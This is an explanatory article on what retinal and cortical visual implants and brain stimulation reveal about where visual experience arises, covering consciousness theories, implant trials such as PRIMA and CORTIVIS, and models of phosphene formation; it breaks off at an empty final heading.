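# Brain implants as evidence about where conscious experience arises in the brain

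## What it means to locate experience in the brain, and what implants can test

Conscious experience is what it is like for someone to see a colour, hear a voice or feel an itch. The brain also processes much information without any such experience. After damage to the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, some people report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can correctly guess some features of what is there when asked. Neurologists call this blindsight. Finding where experience arises is therefore a narrower task than finding where the brain processes sights and sounds.

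Neural implants are devices that surgeons place in or on the nervous system to stimulate it, record from it, or both. Their use in studying experience is largely a by-product of medicine. Surgeons put electrodes into the brains of people with epilepsy to find where seizures start. Engineers build visual prostheses, which stimulate the retina, the optic nerve or the brain to give blind people visual sensations, typically spots or flashes called phosphenes that are not caused by light. Such devices produce an experience, or record brain activity during one, at a known place in a living person's head, so they seem well suited to showing where experience arises, although how far they can do so depends on what "where" means.

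### Three questions about location

One question is which brain processes make up a particular experience, such as seeing a red patch. Since Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed the search in 1990, researchers have called these processes the neural correlate of consciousness. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, define it as the minimal set of neural mechanisms that are jointly sufficient for one conscious percept, thought or memory, under constant background conditions. Without the word "minimal", the whole brain would qualify. The term "correlate" is deliberately cautious, so people who think experience is identical with brain activity and people who think the two are distinct can both look for it.

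Other conditions merely enable the experience. The heart must supply the brain with oxygenated blood, and certain chemical signals must reach the cortex. Without blood flow, the red patch vanishes, but nobody supposes that blood flow is part of seeing red.

A third question is what keeps a person conscious at all, whatever they are seeing. The brainstem, at the top of the spinal cord, plays a large role in this. Koch, in Scientific American's *The Footprints of Consciousness* (2017), likens its chemical signals to a switch, because a small injury in the wrong part of it can put someone into a coma. He adds that these signals cannot produce an experience by themselves, and that people with a working brainstem but widespread destruction of the cortex typically stay in a vegetative state. Most researchers count the brainstem's arousal systems among the enabling conditions. This question needs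 to be kept separate from the other two because a visual prosthesis changes what an awake person sees, not whether they are awake.

The distinction between making up an experience and enabling it is less clear than these definitions suggest. The fusiform face area, a patch of cortex on the underside of the brain, is one of the best candidates for a correlate of seeing a face. It is active when people see faces, stimulating it distorts the faces they see, and damage to it can leave them unable to recognise any. But as Mckilliam (2024) points out in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, no one thinks that a face area kept alive in a dish would see a face. The area is sufficient only inside a working brain. One reply is to call the face area the core of the correlate and everything else an enabling condition. Mckilliam objects that the face area can also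 represent a face unconsciously, so something more has to turn that representation into an experience. The main theories disagree about what that is, and classing it as an enabling condition, like oxygen, would hide their disagreement.

### From the eye to the cortex

Most of the evidence comes from vision, whose wiring is well known. Cells in the retina turn light into electrical signals. The optic nerve carries these to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain, and from there they travel to the primary visual cortex, or V1. Later areas process particular features. *Behavior in Oblivion*, a review of how unseen stimuli affect behaviour, gives the examples of colour in area V4 and motion in area V5. This first pass from lower to higher areas is called the feedforward sweep. Other connections run from higher areas back to V1.

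A minority of signals reach the later areas without passing through V1. In macaque monkeys, 20 to 30 per cent of the cells in those areas still respond after surgeons remove V1, according to *The nature of blindsight*. These side routes are a common explanation for the correct guesses of people with blindsight.

V1 contains a retinotopic map, in which neighbouring points on the cortical surface represent neighbouring points in the visual field. Each hemisphere maps the opposite half of the field, and the centre of gaze takes up far more cortex than the edges. Several later visual areas have their own maps. Koch describes a patient, A.R., in whom a stroke left a pea-sized lesion in the right visual cortex. A.R. permanently lost colour vision, but only in the upper left quarter of his visual field. He also could not read text there, but his perception of brightness, lines, motion and depth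 stayed normal.

Designers of brain-based visual prostheses rely on this map. Current at one point of the cortex should produce a phosphene at one point of the visual field, and current through several electrodes should produce a pattern. But the map only relates places on the cortex to places in the scene. It doesn't show that seeing happens in V1, because it would be just as orderly if V1 only prepared signals for another part of the brain where the seeing took place.

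### Where the theories expect a visual experience to lie

According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that speech, memory and decision-making can all use it. The theory holds that this broadcast begins with a sudden amplification, called "ignition". *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) places the theory's network in higher sensory areas, the parietal cortex and especially the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the frontal lobes).

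Recurrent processing theory, whose best-known advocate is Victor Lamme, holds that the feedforward sweep of signals from lower to higher visual areas is unconscious, and that seeing begins when the higher areas send signals back to lower ones, including V1. The neural correlate of seeing would then be a loop within the visual cortex that doesn't require the front of the brain.

Higher-order theories hold that a representation in the sensory cortex is conscious only if the brain also forms a further representation of it, or at least a pointer to it. Proponents generally look for either one in the prefrontal cortex, according to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human skull.

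Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies an experience with the causal structure of a physical system, meaning how its parts constrain one another's past and future states. Its proponents expect the main site of experience to be a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, spanning temporal, parietal and occipital areas. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) explains that they expect this because the sensory areas there have lattice-like connections, which probably make for an especially integrated system.

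The four theories fall into two pairs on location, and they disagree mainly about whether the neural correlate of experience includes the prefrontal cortex. Some views fit neither pair. For example, *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* argues that V1's own feedforward activity reflects visual experience and that feedback to V1 is unnecessary.

Evidence about where experience arises is of limited use in deciding between theories. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, observe that a result against a prefrontal or a posterior site counts against every theory that predicts that site, and does little to separate those theories from each other. Ferrante and colleagues add that a theorist can respond to an awkward result by changing the proposed site and keeping the theory's mathematical or computational core. Implant results can therefore count against the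 claim that experience depends on the prefrontal cortex much more easily than against the claim that experience is broadcasting.

### What an implant can do, and what follows

An implant can send signals into the brain, record signals from it, replace part of it, or add a new part, and each use can lead to a different kind of inference about where experience arises.

If stimulating the brain through an implant produces a visual experience with no light entering the eye, this suggests that activity starting at the stimulated site is enough for the experience. A magnetic pulse applied through the skull over the visual cortex can also make a sighted person see a phosphene, a perceived flash of light, without surgery. In *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision*, De Graaf and Sack (2014) infer that many of the steps between eye and cortex may be unnecessary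 for experience itself, unless feedback from the cortex to those earlier stages matters.

Stimulation results are hard to interpret because the activity spreads to other areas. De Graaf and Sack describe an experiment in which a pulse over the motion area V5 made people see moving phosphenes. A second pulse over V1 and its neighbour V2, too weak to cause a phosphene itself, dimmed or abolished the moving ones if it came after the first pulse, but had no effect if it came before. So V5 activity produced the experience only when early visual cortex was free to respond to it. Researchers who stimulated only V5 could easily have concluded that activity there was enough to produce the experience.

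When a function is impaired by a stroke, surgery or a current that disrupts a region's normal activity, the loss suggests that the region is necessary for the function, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. It shows that the damage is sufficient to cause the impairment, and *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* warns against concluding that the impairment requires that damage. Different systems can also sometimes produce the same behaviour, a property known as degeneracy. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how degeneracy ended the hope of finding one necessary and sufficient area for each task. Surviving circuits may also take over a lost function with time, and *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* raises the question of whether a region should still be called necessary if the deficit lasts only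 until they do.

Even a clean and permanent loss does not show whether activity in a brain area makes up an experience or only enables it. Pulses over early visual cortex can stop a person from seeing a picture, so activity there is not just an after-effect of seeing, but it could still be either part of the experience or a step leading to it. *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness* doubts that experiments of this kind can support the distinction at all.

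Brain damage that leaves consciousness intact is often more informative. The cerebellum, at the lower back of the brain, holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells. People who lose most of it become clumsy and slur their speech, but Tononi and Koch note that these patients do not complain of any loss of consciousness.

Bypassing a part of the nervous system and replacing it can both suggest that the part is dispensable, but only a bypass tests whether experience can occur without the part's normal function. A prosthesis in the visual cortex, for example, skips the eye and the optic nerve, so if the person sees something, that experience doesn't require the work they normally do. A replacement part is meant to turn the same inputs into the same outputs as the original tissue. Its success would show that the tissue is dispensable as long as something else does its job. Whether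 the job is all that matters is a philosophical question, and thought experiments about replacing neurons one by one are meant to address it.

Mckilliam also gives a reason for caution about dispensability. A turbocharger uses a car's exhaust to compress air and feed it to the engine. Cars run well without one, but in a car that has one, it is part of what turns the wheels. Similarly, a brain region might be dispensable and still be part of the mechanism of experience in everyone who has it. Mckilliam argues that this is true of the prefrontal cortex.

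The least explored use of implants is adding a part. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in neuroprostheses*, mention a prosthesis made of tellurium nanowires that let mice perceive infrared light. This does not show that any experience takes place in the wires, since they may simply send new signals to the animals' existing neural circuits. A researcher would have to rule out that possibility to show that an added part had itself become a site of experience.

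Recording signals from the brain shows which activity correlates with experience. The usual method is to show the same faint picture many times and compare brain activity when the person reports seeing it with activity when they do not. A report is any word, button press or other act that indicates what someone experiences. The comparison picks up the correlate of the experience, but also whatever beforehand affects whether the person sees the picture, such as a lapse of attention, and whatever follows from seeing it, such as preparing to press the button. Electrodes inside the skull show more precisely where and when the activity occurs, but they do not separate these three. Separating them requires a better experimental design or stimulation of the same site.

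Implants are unusual in that they can both record and stimulate brain activity, sometimes through the same electrode. Mckilliam borrows a rule of thumb from the philosopher Carl Craver, which holds that a component probably belongs to a mechanism if setting off the whole phenomenon changes the component and interfering with the component changes the phenomenon. The face area meets both conditions. The rule can still mislead. A rat uses its motor cortex to run through a maze, and runs it badly if that area is damaged, but spatial memory is not in the motor cortex. It is easy to make the same mistake when studying people who have to speak or press a button to report what they see.

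### The radio and the optic nerve

Cutting a radio's power cord silences it, but the sound is not made in the cord, as running the radio on batteries would show. Mckilliam uses a radio to rank influences by how specific and how systematic they are. Mains power is not specific to the music because it also affects the fridge and the lights. The on/off switch is specific but has only two settings. The volume knob gives fine and predictable control, though only while the radio is on, and it does not make the sound either. Precise control over an effect does not show that the effect arises at the point of control, and this also holds for an electrode that makes a phosphene brighter or dimmer.

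Cutting both optic nerves causes blindness. Unlike a radio's power cord, the optic nerve does more than supply power. What a sighted person sees depends in detail on the signals it carries, much as a radio's programme depends on its aerial. Specificity alone therefore cannot rule out the nerve as part of visual experience, but other evidence can. If one eye receives a red grating and the other a green one, people see red and green alternately, switching every few seconds, although the images entering their eyes stay the same. People also have vivid visual dreams with their eyes closed, and some blind people see phosphenes when current reaches their visual cortex directly, bypassing the nerve. No single point is conclusive, since phosphenes are a limited form of seeing and a sleeper's optic nerve may still be active. Together, however, they make a strong case that the nerve delivers signals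 for visual experience but is not part of the experience itself.

The evidence about V1, one relay further on, is mixed. Damage there removes reported sight from the matching part of the visual field, and stimulation of early visual cortex produces phosphenes. But the activity of most V1 neurons tracks the stimulus rather than what the person sees. Mckilliam suggests that V1 acts more like a radio's on/off switch than its volume knob, determining whether later visual areas can shape experience at all. Some other researchers count V1 as part of the neural correlate, while others exclude it.

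## What blind people see with retinal and brain implants

Surgeons have implanted visual prostheses in several hundred blind people since the 1960s. Most sit on or under the retina, and far fewer are in or on the visual cortex. Trials mainly measure what users can do, such as whether they can point to a bright object. These measures are a sensible way to judge a medical device, but they are weak evidence about experience because people with blindsight can also pass some visual tests. Users' descriptions of what they see are therefore more useful than their scores for studying where experience arises.

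### The first cortical implants

In 1968 the physiologist Giles Brindley and the neurosurgeon Walpole Lewin reported that they had placed an array of electrodes over a blind woman's right occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. When they sent current through it, she saw light in the left half of her visual field, according to *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface*. This matches the retinotopic map in sighted people, so at least the map's broad layout remained after she lost her sight. Brindley built and implanted three wireless prototypes, with platinum electrodes in a sheet that he moulded to fit a plaster model of a typical brain. Each produced many phosphenes, according to *Advances in implantable bionic devices for blindness*.

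William Dobelle, working in the United States, slid a Teflon array under the membrane that covers the brain and connected it to the electronics through the skin. His volunteers' phosphenes appeared as soon as the current started and vanished when it stopped. Later reports on his design describe system failures, infections and seizures.

Some early users could read with these implants by seeing braille patterns rather than the shapes of letters. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes a prototype that used six electrodes, each producing a phosphene that served as one of the six dots in a braille cell. The user identified letters with 73 to 85 per cent accuracy. Reading this way requires only that the six phosphenes be distinct and stay in place. A later system with 64 electrodes added a television camera and a processor that picked out edges, and one blind person used it to walk between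 objects in a room.

Electrodes on the surface of the brain need high currents and cannot sit close together, so the phosphenes they produce are coarse. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) credits Edward Schmidt's team at the US National Institutes of Health with overcoming these limits in the 1990s by inserting fine electrodes into the cortex of a blind volunteer. Much smaller currents then produced phosphenes, some of them coloured. Surface and inserted electrodes are both still in use.

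### Implants in the retina

Retinitis pigmentosa, a group of inherited diseases, and age-related macular degeneration kill the retina's light-sensitive cells (photoreceptors) but leave many of its other nerve cells alive. A retinal implant stimulates these remaining cells, which send signals to the brain along the optic nerve as usual.

The most widely used device has been the Argus II, from the Californian company Second Sight. About 400 people received it, all with end-stage disease of the outer retina, according to Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*. A camera on a pair of glasses feeds 60 electrodes on the retina's inner surface. Users could locate objects and detect motion, and some could read letters, but the best acuity on record is 20/1260, which means the user needed letters 63 times as large as a person with normal sight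 would. The resolution is poor partly because the electrodes also excite nerve fibres that come from distant parts of the retina. This can make a flash appear in the wrong place, according to Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025) in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*.

A rival implant, the IRIS II from the French company Pixium Vision, went on sale in 2016. Early users could locate high-contrast objects and recognise pictures. But several implants began to fail within nine to twelve months, and the company withdrew the device in 2018. Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 for lack of money, which left users with uncertain support for the implants in their eyes.

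Shah, Pathuri and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology*, describe artificial vision as mentally tiring and "fundamentally different" from natural vision. It differs in kind as well as sharpness. An Argus II user turns their head to sweep the camera across a scene, sees coarse patches of light, and has to learn what those patches usually mean. Zhou and colleagues cite a long-term study in which all ten participants had stopped using the device, after an average of 3.34 years, because it performed poorly, the images were bad and interpreting them took too much concentration.

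Because people have to learn to use these implants, their reports are harder to use as evidence of what they experience. Someone who reports a doorway ahead may be seeing only two upright streaks of light and inferring the doorway. Brain scans of long-term Argus II users suggest that the primary visual cortex and the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex, become more responsive over time. This could mean that the experience itself improves, but it could equally mean that users get better at interpreting an experience that stays much the same.

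In a trial from 2007 to 2009, researchers placed electrodes over the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in three people with retinitis pigmentosa. Shah and colleagues report that the participants saw phosphenes of varying shape and colour, often yellow, but that these were too irregular to be of much use.

#### PRIMA

The PRIMA implant, which Pixium Vision developed and the American company Science Corporation took over, has given the clearest results so far. The chip is two millimetres square, has 378 light-sensitive pixels and lies under the retina, where the photoreceptors used to be. A camera on the user's glasses captures the scene, and a projector sends it into the eye as near-infrared light. Each pixel turns that light into a small current that stimulates the bipolar cells, which normally receive signals from the photoreceptors. Much of the retina's own processing therefore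 still takes place.

PRIMA is for people with geographic atrophy, an advanced form of macular degeneration that destroys central vision but spares peripheral vision. Its users can therefore compare artificial sight with natural sight at the same moment, which makes their descriptions more useful.

*Simultaneous perception of prosthetic and natural vision in AMD patients* (Palanker, Le Mer and colleagues, 2022) describes the first five patients, aged 66 to 83. Vision in their treated eyes had been worse than 20/400 for two to ten years. All five saw light in what had been a blind area. One patient, whose chip had ended up in the wrong layer of the eye, saw only a blur. The other four saw shapes in a single whitish-yellow shade, which the paper calls "sun-color".

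In a further test, the researchers showed a green bar on an ordinary screen while projecting a second bar, at a different angle, onto the chip alone. The three participants identified the bars' angles correctly at least 92 per cent of the time. They saw the artificial and natural bars together as parts of the same view.

Holz and colleagues report the main trial, which took place at 17 hospitals in five European countries. Surgeons implanted the chip in 38 people with an average age of 79. After a year, three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable for testing. Among the 32 who remained, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. The average gain was about 25 letters. At home, 27 used the device to read letters, numbers or words.

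Much of that gain came from the camera's zoom. Without it, average acuity was 20/417, almost exactly the limit set by the pixel size and close to what the participants' remaining peripheral vision could resolve. Thirty of the 32 participants saw something in the centre of the visual field, where they had been blind, and this is better evidence about experience than the acuity figures.

The trial had no control group, and Science Corporation designed it and analysed the data. Of the 38 participants, 19 had a serious adverse event, most often raised pressure in the eye, though most of these problems cleared up within two months. Scores on a questionnaire about how poor sight affects daily life did not change. Holz and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough for people who see so little.

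On 22 July 2026, Science Corp. announced that PRIMA had received a CE mark, which allows its sale in 30 European countries. The company said it expected the first commercial implantation to take place soon in Germany. The device is not yet on sale in the United States.

### Implants in the visual cortex

A retinal implant cannot help someone whose optic nerve no longer works. Cortical implants bypass both the eye and the nerve, and three research groups have recent results in people.

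The Orion, from the American company Cortigent, is closest to the early devices. Its 60 electrodes lie on the surface of the visual cortex. Zhou and colleagues count six recipients, with up to six years of follow-up. Recipients could locate fist-sized targets and detect a moving bar, according to He and colleagues. This performance alone would not rule out something like blindsight, but Orion users also report phosphenes and can say where they are.

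#### The first CORTIVIS participant

CORTIVIS, a Spanish project, uses penetrating electrodes. Its first participant, Berna Gómez, lost all perception of light within days when a toxic optic neuropathy destroyed her optic nerves. She was 57 and had been blind for 16 years when surgeons inserted a Utah array, a square of 96 needles, into her visual cortex. Each needle was 1.5 millimetres long and 0.4 millimetres from its neighbours. The array stayed in place for six months.

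The first difficulty was that Gómez already saw lights. People with profound blindness often see phosphenes that come and go by themselves, and at first she could not tell these from the ones the current produced. Advanced Science News' *Brain implant helps a blind woman see simple shapes* (2021) reports that she needed two months to learn the difference. Without that training, her saying that she saw a light would have been poor evidence that the electrode had caused it.

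Zhou and colleagues report that 88 of the 96 electrodes eventually produced phosphenes. Fernández, Davis and Normann (2021), in *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*, report that the current needed averaged 66.8 microamps but varied widely between electrodes. When the team used several electrodes at once, each needed less current.

Combinations of electrodes produced simple patterns, such as two close dots from two electrodes and a horizontal line from twelve. What she saw was far from a perfect match for the electrodes used. Four neighbouring electrodes gave her three dots, and one combination unexpectedly looked like a capital L. The team also compared where she saw each phosphene with the position that a standard retinotopic map predicted, and found that phosphenes from the same electrodes shifted somewhat from trial to trial.

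In a test with the whole alphabet, she recognised five letters, I, L, C, V and O, according to *Clinical Progress and Optimization of Information Processing in Artificial Visual Prostheses*. What she saw was confined to an area of her visual field less than four degrees wide, roughly the width of two thumbs at arm's length, according to *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys*. She also found the edges of a line on a board and practised steering through a maze in a video game. An early version of the abstract by Fernández and colleagues adds that she got better at recognising complex patterns over time. She said, "I know I am blind, that I will always be blind."

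Zhou and colleagues count four CORTIVIS participants so far, and He and colleagues report that stimulation produced phosphenes in everyone tested. The reported phosphenes include flickering points like stars, some coloured and some not. During letter tests, some points dropped out or the pattern became distorted. Researchers hope to make the letters easier to read by switching electrodes on one after another, as if tracing the shape.

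#### The Illinois implant and Neuralink's Blindsight

The Intracortical Visual Prosthesis (ICVP), from the Illinois Institute of Technology, covers a larger area with many small wireless arrays of 16 electrodes each. Zhou and colleagues count two recipients, one with 25 arrays (400 electrodes) and the other with 32 (512 electrodes). They report three years of follow-up for one recipient, who must have had the operation by early 2023 because the review appeared in March 2026.

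Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, is developing a cortical prosthesis called Blindsight, in which a camera would send signals wirelessly to electrodes in the visual cortex. It is unrelated to the neurological condition of the same name. In June 2025 Musk said that the first human implantations would come within six to twelve months. By October 2026 that deadline had passed without an implantation, according to AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*. On 3 December 2026 Musk again said that the first implantation was close (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).

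The US Food and Drug Administration gave Blindsight a "breakthrough device" designation in September 2024. The designation speeds up the agency's review but does not mean the agency has found the device safe or effective. Musk has also said that Blindsight will give sight to people who have never seen. That would depend on what the visual cortex can do in someone who has never had sight. There is no evidence from Blindsight in humans so far.

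### A participant whose own sight came back

Alfaro and colleagues describe an unplanned outcome in one of the four CORTIVIS participants, a 65-year-old man who lost sight in both eyes, six weeks apart, when the blood supply to his optic nerves failed. He had been blind for three years and ten months before his operation. He reported no perception of light and scored below chance on a basic test of light and motion. Surgeons placed a 100-electrode array near the border between V1 and V2.

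Two days later, during the first tests of individual electrodes, he said he could see lights and movement in front of him. The researchers knew that new implants can set off spontaneous phosphenes and tried to reassure him. When he insisted, one researcher held their arms in different positions, and he described each one correctly. He said he saw something like a shadow.

Within a month he had the highest possible score on every part of the light and motion test, with either eye and with the implant switched off. Later he could read large letters. His acuity kept rising for six months, until surgeons removed the array. It then fell slowly, but a year and a half after the removal it was still about eleven times its starting value. Even at its best, his sight stayed within the range the World Health Organization classes as blindness.

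Alfaro and colleagues consider spontaneous recovery unlikely, because people with this condition who improve usually do so within two or three months. They suggest that the implant and the stimulation helped nerve cells form or strengthen connections, and that daily visual training contributed. Those processes could explain the months of improvement, but they fit less well with a change that appeared two days after surgery, before he had done much training. Nothing similar happened to the other three participants. He differed from them in having a barely visible reaction to light in his left pupil before the operation, which suggests that a few fibres in that optic nerve still worked.

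The case complicates developers' claims for implants, since a user may see better after surgery for reasons unrelated to artificial vision. One of the first five PRIMA users also improved from 20/800 to 20/200 in the treated eye when tested without the device, and Palanker and colleagues could not say whether the surgery, the stimulation or practice was responsible. A trial therefore has to compare sight with the device on and off. Holz and colleagues did so, and found that average natural acuity had not changed.

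It also suggests that an eye with "no light perception" can still send signals to the brain. Before the operation, electrodes on the man's scalp picked up a response just above the background noise when patterns were shown to his left eye. If that recording is reliable, which is doubtful for a signal so weak, some information from the eye was already reaching his visual cortex while he saw nothing.

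### What follows from bypassing the eye

The PRIMA results are strong evidence that a person can have a visual experience without working photoreceptors in the corresponding part of the retina. In the test by Palanker and colleagues, the second bar existed only as infrared light on the chip, so the participants could not have seen it with their remaining natural sight. They said that they saw it and what colour it was, so they were not merely guessing its angle.

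Cortical implants extend the conclusion to the rest of the eye and the optic nerve. Gómez's phosphenes came with the current and depended on which electrodes carried it. Activity from her eyes could not explain that, even if she had a few working nerve fibres, as the man who recovered some sight might have had. At most, such activity might be background input that the cortex needs before stimulation can have any effect. Testing a person without eyes would settle whether it is needed, and Zhou and colleagues mention one such participant.

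Cortical implants have produced only points, lines and a few letters, so they show that the eye is unnecessary only for simple visual experiences. We don't yet know whether the cortex could support the sight of a face or a landscape without the retina's processing, although vivid dreams suggest that it could. The participants whose histories are described above had also all seen normally for decades. They didn't need their eyes at the time of the experience, but may well have needed them earlier to shape the cortex that the electrodes stimulated.

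Electrodes in or near V1 can make people see light, but this does not show that the experience arises in V1. Current in the retina also makes people see light, at a place that depends on which part of the retina it reaches, and nobody concludes that the experience arises in the retina. Both the retina and V1 pass activity on. V1 sends signals to V2 and later visual areas, and back to the lateral geniculate nucleus. The phosphene could depend on any of these, or on several of them together.

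The retina can be ruled out as the place where visual experience arises only because cortical implants work without it. None of the devices described here rules out V1 in the same way, since they all stimulate either V1 and its immediate neighbours or an earlier stage that feeds into V1. An equivalent test would need electrodes in the areas beyond V1 in a person who has lost V1.

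## How electrical stimulation of the visual cortex becomes a percept

Current from an electrode stimulating V1 can lead a person to report seeing a light, called a phosphene. Researchers understand the early steps, in which the current makes V1 neurons fire, well enough to predict roughly where a phosphene will appear and how large and bright it will be. They know much less about the later steps, which determine whether V1 is a site of the experience or only a stage on the way to it.

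### From a pulse of current to a spot of light

Implants deliver current in trains of pulses. A typical pulse lasts a fraction of a millisecond, and a train might run at 50 pulses a second for half a second. Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, built a computer model of how such a train, delivered through an electrode, produces a phosphene.

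At rest, a neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. Current from the electrode changes the voltage in the fluid around the cell. If the change is uneven along the cell, it shifts the membrane voltage, and once that voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a brief impulse called a spike. The neuron then needs a moment to recover. Each pulse of current is shorter than this recovery time, so it almost never produces more than one spike per neuron. Stronger current therefore makes more neurons fire, including less sensitive ones under the electrode and others farther away, rather than making each neuron fire more spikes per pulse.

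The neurons near the electrode fire almost together. *A Machine Learning-Based Decoder Framework for the Cortical Voltage-Sensitive Dye Responses* reports this synchronised spiking in slices of mouse brain after a single pulse in the middle layers of V1.

Lengthening each pulse brings diminishing returns, because the membrane leaks charge while the pulse is adding it. Fine and Boynton give this leak a time constant of 0.3 milliseconds. After 0.4 milliseconds of steady current, the membrane has reached 74 per cent of its maximum response to that current. Doubling the pulse to 0.8 milliseconds doubles the charge but raises the response only to 93 per cent.

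A slower stage of the model adds up the effects of successive pulses. More pulses per second, or a longer train, make a phosphene brighter and reduce the current a person needs to see it. But neurons that have just fired respond less to the next pulse, so the model predicts little gain above about 64 pulses a second. Brightness also levels off at high currents, because most of the neurons under the electrode are already responding. When the current is barely enough to produce a phosphene, people occasionally see a dark spot instead of a bright one.

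### Cortical magnification

The electrode's place on the retinotopic map affects the phosphene's size as well as its position, because the centre of gaze takes up so much of V1. This property of the map is called cortical magnification. Along a line running outward from the centre of gaze, Fine and Boynton describe the map as

y = 15 × ln(x + 0.5),

where x is the distance from the centre of gaze in degrees and y is the position on the flattened cortex in millimetres.

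Suppose that current activates a strip of visual cortex 3 millimetres long. If the strip starts at the point representing 1 degree from the centre of gaze, it ends at the point for 1.33 degrees and covers a third of a degree of the visual field. If it starts at the point for 20 degrees, it ends at about 24.5 degrees and covers 4.5 degrees. On a screen 57 centimetres away, where one degree is about a centimetre, the strip would correspond to a spot about 3 millimetres wide near the centre of gaze and one about 4.5 centimetres wide in the periphery.

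Real phosphenes near the centre are somewhat larger than this calculation suggests. Each neuron in V1 responds to light from a small patch of the visual field, its receptive field, and the model computes a phosphene by adding up the receptive fields of all the active neurons. Even if current excited neurons at only a single point on the map, the phosphene would be as wide as their receptive fields. Fine and Boynton used measurements from macaques to estimate the spread of a receptive field along its longer axis. Their estimates were 0.24 degrees for neurons at 1 degree from the centre of the visual field and 1.76 degrees for neurons at 20 degrees.

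Patients' drawings show the same trend. In one set of experiments, 13 people with a total of 93 electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex drew the phosphenes they saw, and phosphenes farther from the centre of gaze were larger. The drawn sizes had a correlation of 0.88 with the model's predictions, out of a maximum of 1.

### Why phosphenes do not add up like pixels

When Dobelle and Schmidt ran current through several electrodes in early tests, their volunteers saw several separate lights that didn't form a shape. These results gave little support to the idea that phosphenes behave like pixels on a screen, which would let engineers produce any picture by adding enough electrodes.

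Phosphenes from different electrodes sometimes merge. Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision*, stimulated five electrodes at once in a sighted patient who had them implanted before epilepsy surgery. The patient saw two large phosphenes instead of the expected five. Another set of five electrodes also produced two, in a different part of the visual field. *Percepts evoked by multi electrode stimulation of human visual cortex* (2022) reports that a model of how activity spreads in early visual cortex can predict the number of phosphenes, though not all the details. Participants in that research recognised no forms but could use the pattern of phosphenes to make simple discriminations.

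Overlapping activity explains why phosphenes merge. Another likely problem is that current excites neurons regardless of what they normally respond to. Many neurons in V1 respond best to edges at a particular angle, so a letter T on a page mainly activates those tuned to vertical and horizontal lines. An electrode activates every type within reach, so the visual areas that receive signals from V1 get a combination that no real letter would produce.

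Results with penetrating electrodes are more encouraging. Berna Gómez, the first CORTIVIS participant, recognised a few letters when several of her electrodes were active together. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a review, describes monkeys that learned to identify letters such as T and L on a screen and then recognised them as patterns of phosphenes without being trained on phosphenes. Penetrating electrodes may do better because they need much less current. One blind participant in Beauchamp and colleagues' study needed at least 3,500 microamps per surface electrode, more than fifty times Gómez's average. A smaller current activates less cortex, which leaves more room between neighbouring phosphenes.

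### Tracing a letter over time

Beauchamp and colleagues compare the problem to writing on someone's palm. Pressing several blunt probes into the palm in the shape of a Z feels like a vague touch, but a Z traced with one probe is easy to recognise. They therefore tried tracing letters on the visual cortex by activating electrodes one after another.

Researchers used current steering to fill the gaps between electrodes. When two neighbouring electrodes share the current, the strongest effect falls somewhere between them, as if a third electrode were there. A blind participant marked each phosphene on a touchscreen. One electrode alone produced a phosphene 13.3 degrees to the right of the centre of gaze, and its neighbour produced one at 5.4 degrees. As the researchers shifted current from the first electrode to the second in steps, the phosphene appeared at 11.4, 9.8 and 8.0 degrees. When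 they swept current smoothly along five electrodes in 400 milliseconds, the participant described the result as "like a line being drawn" and rated its continuity 8 out of 10.

They then tested letter shapes in sighted patients and two blind people. About three quarters of the electrodes were over V1 and the rest over V2. None of the participants had any training.

| Participant | Task | Correct | Chance |
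|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted patient | Tell four letter-like forms apart | 15 of 23 | 25% |
| First blind participant, five electrodes | Name one of five forms | 14 of 15 | 20% |
| Second blind participant, six electrodes | Name one of four forms | 37 of 40 | 25% |
| Second blind participant, 86 forms a minute | Say whether a line went up or down | 26 of 30 | 50% |
| Second blind participant, 30 forms a minute | Name one of three forms | 33 of 36 | 33% |

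Activating the same electrodes together never produced a recognisable letter in any participant. Beauchamp and colleagues couldn't measure how much better tracing was, because they had no successes to compare it with.

These scores do not by themselves show that the participants saw letters. If five electrodes each produce a distinct phosphene, a person could work out the letter by remembering the order of the lights. The first blind participant probably did this. That person's implant could activate only one electrode about every two seconds, so a letter took about ten seconds and looked like a series of separate phosphenes. The participant still named 14 of 15 correctly. The evidence is stronger that the second participant saw a shape, because they described a continuous line and could identify forms quickly. They called one pattern "N as in Nancy".

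Tracing may work because it keeps phosphenes from merging. Beauchamp and colleagues also suggest that the moving point activates the brain's motion-processing circuits, which then help the brain perceive a form. If so, an important part of seeing the letter would depend on areas other than those that received the current. Several members of the team had research funding from Second Sight, which made the implants, and the team has filed for a patent on the method.

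### The virtual patient

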